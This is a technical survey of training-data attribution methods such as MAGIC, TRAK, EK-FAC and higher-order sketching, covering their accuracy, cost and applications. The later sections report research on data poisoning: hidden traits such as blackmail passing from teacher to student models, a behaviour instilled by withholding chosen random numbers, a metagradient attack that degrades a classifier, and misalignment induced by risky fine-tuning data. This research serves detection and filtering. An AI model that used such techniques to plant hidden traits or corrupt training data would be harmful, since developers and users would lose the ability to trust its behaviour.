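### Single blocks and types of data

The rankings of individual blocks did not carry over to other training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, and the rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The correlations between seeds of the smaller model ranged from 0 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

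A score can be accurate for its own run and still be almost useless for a run with a different seed. If the correlation between seeds is 0.08, and the seeds share only the average effect, then estimating that effect with a correlation of 0.9 would require averaging about 50 runs.

Patterns by type of data were more stable. Lee and colleagues took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful, and compared each type's share of these groups with its share of all the data. In a separate experiment, they deleted whole types of data. The table shows both results for the checkpoint at which the larger model solved 17 problems. In the middle columns, 1 is the value expected by chance.

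| Type of data | Among the most helpful blocks | Among the most harmful blocks | Problems solved after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples are among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks because their scores vary widely around an average near zero. Suppose all scores follow bell curves centred on zero, and worked examples, an eighth of the data, have scores spread 1.6 times as widely as the rest. Their share of each extreme would then be about 2.7 times their share of the data.

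Worked examples probably have larger effects because they use the same layout as the test problems, so training on them changes the predictions that the query measures. This can make those predictions better or worse. For example, a block might improve the model's multiplication but also strengthen its tendency to multiply before adding, which is wrong for the test problems. Most web text has little to do with these predictions, so it rarely appears at either extreme.

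The same types of text stood out across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, but the pattern depends on what the model has already learned. In the larger model's last window, worked examples fell to 1.44 times their share of the most helpful blocks, and web text rose to 0.77.

### Deleting a whole type of data

In the deletion experiment, Lee and colleagues removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds for each type. Without worked examples, the model went from solving 17 problems to none. When they removed the same number of random blocks, it solved 148.

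Summing the scores would have given little warning of this, since the average score of each type was small and changed sign between windows. Worked examples can replace one another. Removing one block has little effect while the model can still learn the same layout from thousands of others, but removing them all leaves no examples of it. The same problem arises in the first section's example of two documents that state the same fact. The deletion also involved far more training than the 100 steps that the scores covered, so it was well outside the range in which Lee and colleagues had validated them.

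The result for worked examples is hard to interpret as evidence about arithmetic, because only they use the test's layout. A model trained without them could know how to calculate the answer but fail to write it in the required form. The result for primitive facts is more informative. These facts contain neither the layout nor any multi-step calculation, yet the model solved 22 fewer problems after they were deleted than after random deletion.

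Part of that loss may come from training on less arithmetic overall. Deleting one type of arithmetic lowered the share of arithmetic in the data to 42.9%, while random deletion left it at 50%. Deleting web text raised it to 57.1%, which could explain why the model solved more problems than it did after random deletion.

The four types of arithmetic rank in the same order in the columns for helpful blocks and for deletion. This suggests that the extremes of the scores can show which types of data matter most, even when the scores of single blocks are unreliable. But two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24. In the smaller model, deleting worked examples again reduced the number of solved problems to zero, while the effect of deleting primitive facts was too small to distinguish from noise.

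### Why some runs are predictable

The number of training steps does not fully explain where MAGIC succeeds. The table compares tests from the different studies.

| Test | Training covered | Steps | Examples per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | Whole run | 600 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2, *Bergson* | Fine-tuning | 288 | 64 | 0.98 |
| 152M model, Lee and colleagues | Window | 100 | 512 | 0.86–0.99 |
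| 86M model, Lee and colleagues | Window | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 86M model, Lee and colleagues | Whole run, with cap | 30,518 | 64 | 0.17–0.22 |

The number of training steps does not explain why MAGIC failed for the 86-million-parameter model, since it failed over 400 steps there but was accurate over 600 steps for ResNet-9. Small batches and a high learning rate do not explain the difference either. GPT-2 used only 64 passages per step, and its published settings have a peak learning rate of 0.0008, four times the constant rate that Lee and colleagues used in their windows.

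Smoothness is a more likely explanation. Ilyas and Engstrom had adjusted the ResNet-9 training procedure to make it smooth, and GPT-2 was already pretrained. The 86-million-parameter model was still learning its skill, and at that stage a small change in the data may have larger and less regular effects. Bergson's guide likewise describes the scores as valid only when training is metasmooth. Researchers could test this by measuring metasmoothness for windows of different lengths and comparing it with the LDS.

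The successful tests all involved small random deletions and either an image classifier, fine-tuning or a short window of training. In the one test that covered a language model's entire training from scratch, the predictions were not reliable, and that model was trained on a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what large language models use. None of these retraining experiments supports using a document's metagradient to predict the effect of leaving it out of a large model's early pretraining.

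## Many queries and larger deletions

MAGIC has two practical limits even where its scores are accurate. It needs a separate backward pass through training for every query. It also predicts the effect of a deletion by adding up the deleted examples' individual scores, and this prediction can fail when the deletion is large or the examples are related.

### How costs grow with the number of queries

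Most of the computation in TRAK and EK-FAC happens once, before the first query. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK with m models computes m(n + k) gradients for n training examples and k queries. With ten models and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, one query requires 500,010 gradients and a thousand queries require 510,000, only 2% more.

EK-FAC also needs little computation per query. By Grosse and colleagues' formula, applying a layer's inverted curvature matrices to one query takes around 20 billion operations if the layer has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. Running 5,000 tokens through the layer takes about as many. MAGIC needs as much computation per query as several training runs.

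The table extends Ilyas and Engstrom's timings for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor to larger numbers of queries.

| Queries | MAGIC | TRAK or EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 5 to 25 hours |
| 50 | 12.5 hours | roughly the same |
| 500 | 5 days | roughly the same |
| 1,000 | 10 days | roughly the same |

TRAK may lose some of this advantage on larger networks. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that nobody has established how long the projected gradients must be as networks grow. In the worst case, their length would have to grow in proportion to the network's size.

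### The influence matrix

Different queries may depend on similar training data, so computing each query's scores from scratch could waste computation. Chen and colleagues arrange the scores in an influence matrix Y, with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Row q is the metagradient of query q. MAGIC computes one row per backward pass, and Chen and colleagues ask how well they can estimate the whole matrix with fewer passes than rows.

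By the chain rule, the table is a product of two matrices:

Y = VᵀJ

Each column of V is the gradient of one query with respect to the final parameters. Each column of J is the rate at which the final parameters change as the weight of one training example changes. J is too large to write out. For the ResNet-9, which has 10 million parameters, it would have 500 billion entries.

REPLAY never forms J, but it can multiply J by any vector. It normally starts from the gradient of one query, v, and returns vᵀJ, which is that query's row. If it starts instead from a weighted sum of query gradients, Vz, it returns

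(Vz)ᵀJ = zᵀY

which is the same weighted sum of the rows. One backward pass can therefore measure any combination of queries, and the cost does not depend on how many queries the combination includes.

The model with the points 1, 2 and 6 shows how this can save work. At the minimum, θ = 3, the scores for the query θ are −0.67, −0.33 and 1. The query θ² has a gradient of 6 there, so its scores are six times as large. With one parameter, a single pass is enough for every query. One pass may not be enough for a network with millions of parameters, but a few combinations may still capture much of what the rows have in common.

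Chen and colleagues estimate each row by its projection, the closest vector they can build from the measured combinations. Suppose two queries have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and one pass measures their sum, (3, 3). The closest multiple of (3, 3) to either row is (1.5, 1.5), so both queries get the same estimate, which captures what they share but not how they differ.

Finding the right multiple requires the dot product of the measured combination, c, with each unknown row. For query q this is v_qᵀJc. The vector Jc is the rate at which the final parameters change when all the data weights move together in the direction c, and it is the same for every query. Forward-mode differentiation is too slow for 50,000 separate weights, but it can compute Jc because only one direction is involved. The dot product of Jc with each query gradient then gives v_qᵀJc for every query, so each measurement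 takes one backward pass and one forward pass.

### MAGE and SPELL

The best combinations to measure depend on the goal. Suppose two queries have the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and there is time for only one measurement:

| Measured direction | Relative reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity to the exact rows |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Measuring (1, 0) recovers the large row perfectly and gives no information about the small one. Missing the small row barely increases the reconstruction error, because the error is a sum of squares and the small row contributes almost nothing to it. The LDS compares rankings separately for each query, so both queries count equally. Chen and colleagues show that a query's LDS is approximately the cosine similarity between its estimated and exact rows when the exact scores predict retraining well.

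Each goal has its own method, and MAGE is the one designed for low reconstruction error. The ideal measurements would be the leading singular directions of Y, but finding those requires Y itself. MAGE instead measures the leading eigenvectors of VᵀV, the matrix of dot products between query gradients, in order. This works well if queries with similar gradients also have similar scores.

SPELL is designed for a high LDS, so it treats all rows as if they had the same length. It estimates each row's true length from the part it has measured so far, and sets a minimum for these estimates so that one badly underestimated row cannot dominate the next measurement. The estimates are unreliable at first, so SPELL follows MAGE for at least the first ten measurements.

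The table shows results for 500 queries, with the LDS measured after removing a random 1% of the training data. TinyStories is the collection of simple stories used to fine-tune a language model.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 LDS | TinyStories error | TinyStories LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
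| Random combinations | 50 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 50 single queries | 50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

SPELL makes the best predictions for the compute it uses, but with a tenth of MAGIC's passes it is less than half as accurate. Choosing better combinations would not help much, because the 500 rows differ too much for 50 combinations to describe them. Chen and colleagues used the full matrix to find the combinations that would be ideal under their approximation, and with 50 passes these reached an LDS of only 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

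The two methods rank so differently because some queries have far larger scores than others. On CIFAR-10, row lengths spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and the quarter of queries with the longest rows accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. With 500 passes for 1,000 queries, MAGE had a reconstruction error of 0.0045, but its average error per query was 0.447.

MAGE can still be the better choice for predicting retraining if the user cares mainly about queries with large scores. In that test, its LDS for the half of queries with the longest rows was 0.91 to 0.92, matching MAGIC's with half as many backward passes. For the quarter with the shortest rows, it was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for SPELL and 0.88 for MAGIC. Users can tell in advance which queries have long rows, because ranking queries by gradient length gives almost the same order as ranking them by row length.

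Chen and colleagues compared only methods that use metagradients, so their study does not show whether SPELL is better than TRAK or EK-FAC for the same amount of compute. At Ilyas and Engstrom's speed, 50 backward passes would take 12.5 hours, not counting the forward passes. TRAK or EK-FAC could score all 500 queries in roughly the same time. The better of the two had an LDS of 0.25 in Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 test, compared with SPELL's 0.34, but the two studies trained their networks differently.

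### When effects add up

MAGE and SPELL reduce the compute needed to calculate the scores but still add them up. *TRAK* notes that nearly all attribution methods do this, and that a first-order approximation in the data weights is equivalent to assuming additivity, meaning that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, give a reason to expect this to work for random subsets. They include each training example independently with probability p and average the output over training noise. They split this output into a constant, an effect for each example, an effect for each pair, and so on for larger groups. These parts are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to the average squared output. Let R be the share of the average squared output that comes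 from pairs and larger groups. The average squared error of the best linear predictor is exactly the same share.

To bound R, they compare two overlapping training sets. The second set copies each example's status, in or out, from the first with probability ρ and otherwise draws it again. Let h be the average product of the two outputs, divided by the average squared output. Redrawing leaves the constant's contribution to h unchanged, multiplies that of single examples by ρ, and multiplies that of pairs and larger groups by ρ² or less. So h is at most (1 − R) + Rρ², which rearranges to

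R ≤ (1 − h)/(1 − ρ²)

If models trained on different random samples behave similarly, h is close to 1 and R must be small. With ρ = 0.05 and h = 0.95, R is at most about 0.05. Saunshi and colleagues found that h was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 test examples. With a more precise method, they estimated that R was below 0.1 for almost half of them.

This is weaker support for additivity than it seems, because the total includes the constant. Suppose an output averages 10 and varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 1. The variation then makes up just under 1% of the average squared output, so R would be below 0.01 even if none of the variation were additive. This may partly explain why Saunshi and colleagues found a much worse fit for test examples near the decision boundary, where the average output is close to zero. The high correlations that Ilyas and colleagues measured for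 datamodels are more direct evidence, since a constant cannot raise a correlation.

### Related examples

Saunshi and colleagues also show that adding up individual effects can badly underestimate the effect of removing a group of related examples. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly only if its training set contains at least 11 of 21 related images, and each is included with probability 0.9. One image makes a difference only when exactly 10 of the other 20 are present, which happens about six times in a million. Adding up the individual effects predicts that removing all 21 lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 0.0001, but the chance actually falls from almost 1 to 0. They prove that in such cases the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

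Measuring a different output can sometimes fix this. Suppose each of ten related documents raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, from −5 with none of them to 5 with all ten. Removing one document lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982, so adding up ten such effects predicts a fall of 0.11, but the true fall is 0.99. In log-odds, removing each document lowers the output by exactly 1, so the sum is correct. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to a similar quantity, which may have helped them find additive effects.

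But changing the scale doesn't help when two documents state the same fact, as in the first section, because removing only one of them has no effect on any scale.

Gunn objects to relying on additivity because the effect of deleting related examples matters in practice. Suppose a model generates an image that resembles an artist's work. To find out whether the artist's work in the training data was the cause, one would predict how likely the image would be if all of that work, which is likely to be closely related, had been left out. Gunn also points out that more computation cannot reduce the error from additivity.

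Several other methods try to include interactions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples by expanding the query to second order. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes additive scores counting near-duplicates more than once, the opposite of the error with the two documents. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* fits interactions directly to training results. In a test with 24 groups of data and 1,024 observations, its main model predicted joint removals more accurately than the nine other types it was compared with. This approach suits a small number of groups better than thousands of individual examples.

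### Sketching the higher-order terms

Gunn's approach is to keep more terms of the Taylor series. Let u_i = 1 − w_i be the fraction of example i that is removed, so that u = 0 is ordinary training. Near that point,

f = f₀ + Σ a_i u_i + Σ a_ij u_i u_j + …

The coefficients a_i are the metagradient with its sign flipped, and the a_ij describe interactions between pairs. For two documents that state the same fact, the formula from the first section, w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂, becomes 1 − u₁u₂. Its linear terms are zero, but the pair term correctly predicts that the model loses the fact when both documents are removed.

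Storing all the coefficients is impractical, since CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion for pairs alone. Gunn stores random summaries of them, called sketches:

1. Draw a random complex number g_i for each training example.
2. Train the model with u_i = g_i·x, where x is a symbol instead of a number. Every quantity in the training run becomes a polynomial in x. Drop all powers of x above a chosen order s.
3. Save the final parameters, each of which is now a polynomial.
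4. Repeat with new random numbers.

This is a form of forward-mode differentiation, so it needs no backward pass and no record of earlier states. Working with polynomials multiplies the compute needed for training by roughly s log s.

To predict a query, one evaluates it on the saved polynomials, which gives another polynomial. For the two documents it is 1 − g₁g₂x². To predict the effect of removing both, one multiplies the coefficient of x² by (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂)²/2, where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. If the g_i have an average squared size of 1, the result averages −1 over many random draws, which is the correct effect. For order r, the multiplier is the r-th power of the sum over all deleted examples, divided by r factorial. (Gunn also rescales the random numbers, which changes these constants.)

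The numbers have to be complex so that unrelated effects cancel. Suppose the output contains the term u₁², which involves only example 1. With real numbers, this term would add g₁²g₂²/2 to the prediction for removing only example 2, which is never negative and averages 0.5 instead of 0. With complex numbers, the corresponding product has a random phase and averages 0.

Gunn's scheme doesn't need the query until after training, so one set of saved data works for any query and any deletion, unlike MAGIC's backward pass. The scheme therefore addresses both of MAGIC's limits, but its predictions are noisy.

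The noise is worst for small random deletions. With 500 random draws and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the estimated linear scores would correlate with the exact ones at only about 0.14. The sketch is more useful for a group of related examples that together account for much of the query's sensitivity to the data, because their combined effect can be much larger than the noise.

### The stability condition

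Gunn proves a bound on the error under an assumption called stability. Let ‖T_r‖ be the square root of the sum of all the squared coefficients of order r. The training function is α-stable if

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B)/B^r for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

The coefficients must therefore shrink quickly as the order rises, at a rate described by the function α. The condition applies only to the full path from data weights to query, so training may be erratic in ways that do not affect the query.

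If the condition holds, the prediction for removing any d examples has an error of at most ε · α(4√d), with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses ε and δ, and the order s only has to be about log₄(2/ε). Leaving out constants and logarithms of ε, the costs are:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparation | log(1/δ)/ε² training runs |
| Storage | log(1/δ)/ε² models |
| Each prediction | log(1/δ)/ε² evaluations of the query, plus looking up the deleted examples' random numbers |

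More random draws reduce the error here, but halving it takes four times as many. For GPT-2 small, 500 draws and three orders would take about 1.5 terabytes of storage.

The guarantee can require a lot of computation even in simple cases. For the two documents, α(B) is 0.71B², so α(4√2) is about 23. With the constants in Gunn's proof, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 99% probability would take about 46 million random draws. The proof's bound on the variance implies that 3,200 draws are enough for a standard error of 0.1 or less. But retraining once without the documents would give the exact answer for every query, so the scheme saves computation only if the user wants to test more deletions than draws.

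The stability condition also excludes some real training runs. It covers order 1, so it limits the size of the metagradient. In the full training run where Lee and colleagues saw the calculation overflow, α would have to be so large that the error bound would be useless.

Gunn tested the condition on microgpt, a very small language model trained on a list of names for 1,000 steps, one name per step. As with MAGIC, the training procedure needed changes, so Gunn moved the optimizer's ε inside the square root, raised it to 10⁻³, and replaced the network's kinked activation function with a smooth one. The estimated size of the coefficients then fell faster than exponentially up to order 100, roughly like 2^(−r^1.5) at order r, as stability requires.

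Gunn then predicted how the loss on the name "max" would change without the 18 training names that contain an "x". The exact linear prediction was inaccurate for this group of related examples. Second- and third-order predictions made with 500 random draws were more accurate, although the noise grew with the order.

This shows that the scheme can work, but the test covered only one deletion and one query in a tiny model. Gunn did not measure how α changes with model size or the amount of training data, though this will largely determine whether the scheme is practical for larger models.

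The only evidence from a larger model concerns prompts, not training data. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to predict how removing part of a prompt changes a language model's answer. It adds backpropagation, which makes the estimates less noisy, and proves that the number of model evaluations needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the prompt. In a test of Llama-3.2-1B on a prompt with 12 passages, the coefficients shrank over all four orders measured, after the passage containing the answer was set aside. Adding backpropagation in the same way for training data would require differentiating backward through training for each query, which Gunn's scheme avoids.

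## What the scores have been used for

Predicting the effect of removing random training examples tests whether scores are accurate, but useful scores must also help someone make a decision. A developer choosing training data may only need to know which examples help and which do harm, and can check the selection by training a model on it. Someone who wants to credit an artist for a generated image has a different problem, because the artist's work may have had no measurable effect on that image.

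### Metagradient descent

A single metagradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change in the training data, because the metagradient itself changes as the data changes. Engstrom and colleagues therefore make many small changes, a method they call metagradient descent. They compute the metagradient, adjust the training set slightly to lower the loss on a target task, retrain and repeat.

Removing the 6 from the points 1, 2 and 6 changes θ by −1.5. A single prediction gives −1. If we instead lower the 6's weight in four steps of 0.25 and recalculate the slope each time, the predicted changes add up to −1.35, which is closer to the true change.

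To select data, Engstrom and colleagues give each candidate example a count c_i, the number of copies in the training set. They can't differentiate with respect to whole copies, so they add an extra term to the loss at one late training step. It contains every candidate with a weight of zero, which leaves training unchanged but still has a derivative g_i for each candidate. A negative g_i means that slightly more of example i should lower the target loss. The update is

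c_i ← c_i − m_i · sign(g_i)

where m_i is 1 for a random fraction of the candidates and 0 for the rest, and counts cannot fall below zero. Because the extra term covers every candidate, an example with no copies in the current training set can still enter it. The update uses only the sign of each score, so it can work even when the sizes are badly wrong.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* tests the method on DataComp-small, a competition in which all entrants use the same training procedure but choose their own data from a pool of captioned internet images. The score is the trained model's average result on 38 benchmarks. Metagradient descent overtook the previous best method within a few rounds, and eventually beat it by about as much as that method beat random selection. However, its target examples came from the same kinds of tasks as the benchmarks, including ImageNet's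 training set, so the result shows that metagradients can tailor data to a known goal, which is easier than finding data that is good for everything.

Engstrom and colleagues instruction-tuned Gemma-2B on data chosen for one of two tests. LESS, an earlier method, also uses gradients to select data.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
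| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

These gains are small, and there were signs of overfitting, since the method adjusted 270,679 counts to fit only a handful of target examples.

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter a small fraction of CIFAR-10's training images, aiming to lower the classifier's accuracy as much as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had only lowered it to 91%.

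### Deciding which robot demonstrations to collect

*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses MAGIC to decide which robot demonstrations to collect next, whereas data selection usually starts from examples that already exist. The robots learn by imitating the demonstrations, each of which takes human work, often by a person steering the robot by remote control. The aim is to prepare a robot for a place where little recording is possible, such as a customer's home, by recording demonstrations elsewhere.

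A model that understands images and text proposes practice tasks, and people or scripted controllers record a few demonstrations of each. GUILD then repeats a loop:

1. Train the robot's control model on everything collected so far.
2. Use MAGIC to score each demonstration by its effect on the loss on a small set of demonstrations from the target setting.
3. Average the scores for each practice task, and collect another batch from the task with the best average.
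4. After several rounds, show the ranking to the proposing model and ask it for new tasks.

The average score estimates the value of one more demonstration of the same kind. That value should fall as the robot gets enough practice, so GUILD recalculates it after every batch.

In simulation, Dass and colleagues chose three target tasks and collected data only from the 16 other scenes. GUILD matched or beat every alternative, including collecting equally from all proposed tasks and choosing tasks by visual similarity to the target. It also did better than the average of eight roboticists who planned the collection themselves.

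On a real robot with four target tasks, GUILD did about 25% better on average than collecting data equally from the proposed tasks. In a related test with a fixed pool of 49 practice tasks, it beat training on the whole pool, which included data from the target environment. Each real-robot result comes from 20 attempts, so a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The averages are more reliable than the results for single tasks.

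The main comparison is good evidence that feedback from attribution improves data collection. But MAGIC was the only attribution method it included, so TRAK or influence functions might have worked as well.

### Learning a rule for weighting data

Metagradient descent normally learns a separate number for every example, which is no help with data that arrives later. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* replaces these numbers with a rule that calculates the weight from the example's features:

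w_i = log(1 + exp(a · x_i + b))

Here x_i is a list of 4,608 numbers that an existing text model produces from example i. The formula keeps every weight positive and has 4,609 adjustable numbers, however large the dataset is. The chain rule converts the metagradient for the data weights into a gradient for a and b.

The researchers also update the weights during training instead of only after a full run. They divide the run into segments, differentiate through one segment, update the weights and continue from the current model. With ten segments, they can make ten updates for roughly the computation of one update after a full run. But performance fell significantly when the segments shrank to about a single training step.

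One test used reward models, which rate a language model's answers and learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. The training set was 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare AI models. The goal was to predict preferences on science, mathematics and coding questions.

Training with a separate weight for each example gave a test loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than the loss of about 0.68 with equal weights. Selecting data with TRAK gave 0.619 at best, and TracIn and influence functions did worse. A model that always gave both answers even odds would have a loss of 0.693, so the model trained with equal weights had barely learned the task, and the task remained hard even with separate weights.

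This comparison favours weighting, which kept every example and revised its weights repeatedly, while the other methods scored the data once and kept only some of the examples. The comparison therefore does not separate out how much of the gain came from more accurate derivatives.

Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A rule learned on about 50,000 examples also worked on the larger Arena collection, although most of those examples had not been used to learn it. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings of text blocks hardly carried over between seeds. A rule based on features has to treat similar examples alike, which may remove some of the noise specific to one run. That can't be the whole explanation, because the separate weights also worked on larger models. Repeated updates may also have averaged out some of the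 noise.

The target can also differ from the training loss. In one test, the goal was to rank AI models in the same order as human voters. Weighting the training examples for this goal raised the rank correlation from 0.541 to 0.625, while training directly on the goal lowered it to 0.325.

### Where social reasoning comes from

Researchers can check selected data by training on it, but they can't repeat a large model's pretraining to check every explanation of its behaviour. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the pretraining text that supports social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, a language model with public training data. They used TrackStar, which compares rescaled gradients and needs far less computation than metagradients.

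The scores of single documents were too noisy to show which kinds of text mattered. Matlin and colleagues therefore sorted the documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 groups, and combined the scores within each group. They had sampled 5.68 million documents, almost 10,000 per group on average. Averaging that many scores reduces the errors about a hundredfold if they are independent, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the documents in a group share, such as a bias toward a certain writing style.

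One study used the scores to compare four benchmarks, which tested social reasoning, social-science knowledge, scientific reasoning, and scientific and technical knowledge. Social and scientific reasoning drew on different kinds of text, and this difference was larger than the one between the two kinds of knowledge. Literature, for example, scored highly for SocialIQA, the social-reasoning test.

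SocialIQA may be an unusual test, though. The study's data release, *Capabilibara*, compares different benchmarks' patterns of scores over the 576 groups. SocialIQA's pattern correlated at most 0.21 with the others, while the comparison benchmarks correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect this particular test rather than social reasoning in general.

To check for a causal effect, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the 200 most influential documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents reduced performance on the matching benchmark more. The effect on SocialIQA was small but statistically clear, at about 1.6 percentage points.

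The same-topic controls are a strength because they show that the scores contain information beyond the topic label. But unlearning changes a finished model, much as the proximal Bregman response function does, so it cannot show what the model would have learned without those documents. The unlearning results held for two other 7-billion-parameter models trained on different text, but the map of influential text did not transfer to them.

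### Traits spread over many examples

Grouping helps when the influential text has a recognizable topic. It is less useful in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's answers and can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits from answers that do not visibly show them. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes earlier work in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student even after researchers had removed the obvious examples.

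Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) tested filtering on ordinary assistant behaviour. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo-3 7B on about 25,000 examples and scored the examples for seven behaviours, such as giving both sides of an argument. They scored them with EK-FAC influence functions, two methods based on the model's internal activations, and an AI judge that read each example. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, none of the methods clearly beat random removal; the exception was refusing harmful requests.

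One of the seven behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the behaviour less common. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems produced many of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring out what it had learned. If so, low scores for every example would be correct, and better attribution would not make filtering work.

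Filtering worked when the unwanted behaviour had a narrow source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless examples. Training on the risky advice makes a model misaligned more generally. Each filtering method removed 6,000 examples from the mixture.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
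| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the method based on activation changes, but removing the examples it chose left twice as many misaligned answers as removing those chosen by the other method. Counting the "bad" examples a method finds is therefore an unreliable substitute for retraining. *Concept Influence*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that attribution can be used to reduce or increase misalignment in models fine-tuned on narrow datasets.

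*GhostBusters* uses a test case with a known hidden trait and matching sets of poisoned and clean answers. Its method for discovering the trait, GradDiff, does not require the trait to be specified in advance. To remove a known trait, the study used MAGIC, according to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a humorous AI-written summary. By its account, replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones lowered the rate at which the student mentioned the hidden subject from 63% to 37% when MAGIC chose them, and to 61% when the choice was random. A new variant called SwapMagic lowered it to 31%. These second-hand figures suggest that metagradients can find a spread-out signal, but the test case was unrealistically easy, according to the summary.

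Long and Paulo (2026) studied a still subtler signal in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained language models to continue lists of random numbers, without a teacher model. They used a first-order estimate to predict how much training on each number would push the model toward naming a certain favourite animal. When they retrained the original model and left selected numbers out of the loss, its stated favourite changed. The most effective numbers differed between seeds and data orders, so a useful explanation here had to be specific to one training recipe and run.

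### Credit for generated images

Artists and photographers might want credit or payment when an image generator uses their work. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) argue that this is often impossible for individual contributors. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, and measured how much a generated image changes when a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist are removed from the training data. The largest change that any one of these removals causes is the "counterfactual radius".

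Retraining without each unit would take too long, so they used a design from their earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They trained several diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove a unit, they dropped every model trained on it from the average.

Four models, for example, allow six units, each used to train a different pair of models. If the pair trained on one unit is dropped, at least one of the two remaining models was trained on each of the other five units. Twenty models, with each unit used to train ten of them, allow 184,756 units.

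Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The counterfactual radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. This happened for single images, people and artists, whether they measured the change in pixels or in meaning. It also happened when they always divided the data into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1% of it. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image was missing.

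In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls this the first exact method for efficient large-scale deletion. It is exact for the ensemble, but an ordinary generator is a single model. Averaging several models can hide effects that depend on one training run, so removing an image may change an ensemble's output less than a single model's. To check this, Dai and Gifford retrained 1,280 ordinary models, each without one image, and again found that removing an image had less effect when there was more training data. But those training sets had only 256 and 1,024 digits. Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble, so the claim about them is an extrapolation.

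Large image generators produce near-copies of training images in exceptional cases, around one in a million, and such a copy may well depend on its original.

Resemblance becomes a worse guide to influence as the training set grows. For one image generated by a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the generated image largely unchanged. For a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the artist behind the closest match changed the image significantly.

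If removing any single image changes almost nothing, correct leave-one-out scores will all be close to zero, and ranking them will not reveal a hidden source, even with more accurate metagradients. Dai and Gifford suggest that the decay occurs because many training images contain the same useful features and can replace one another.

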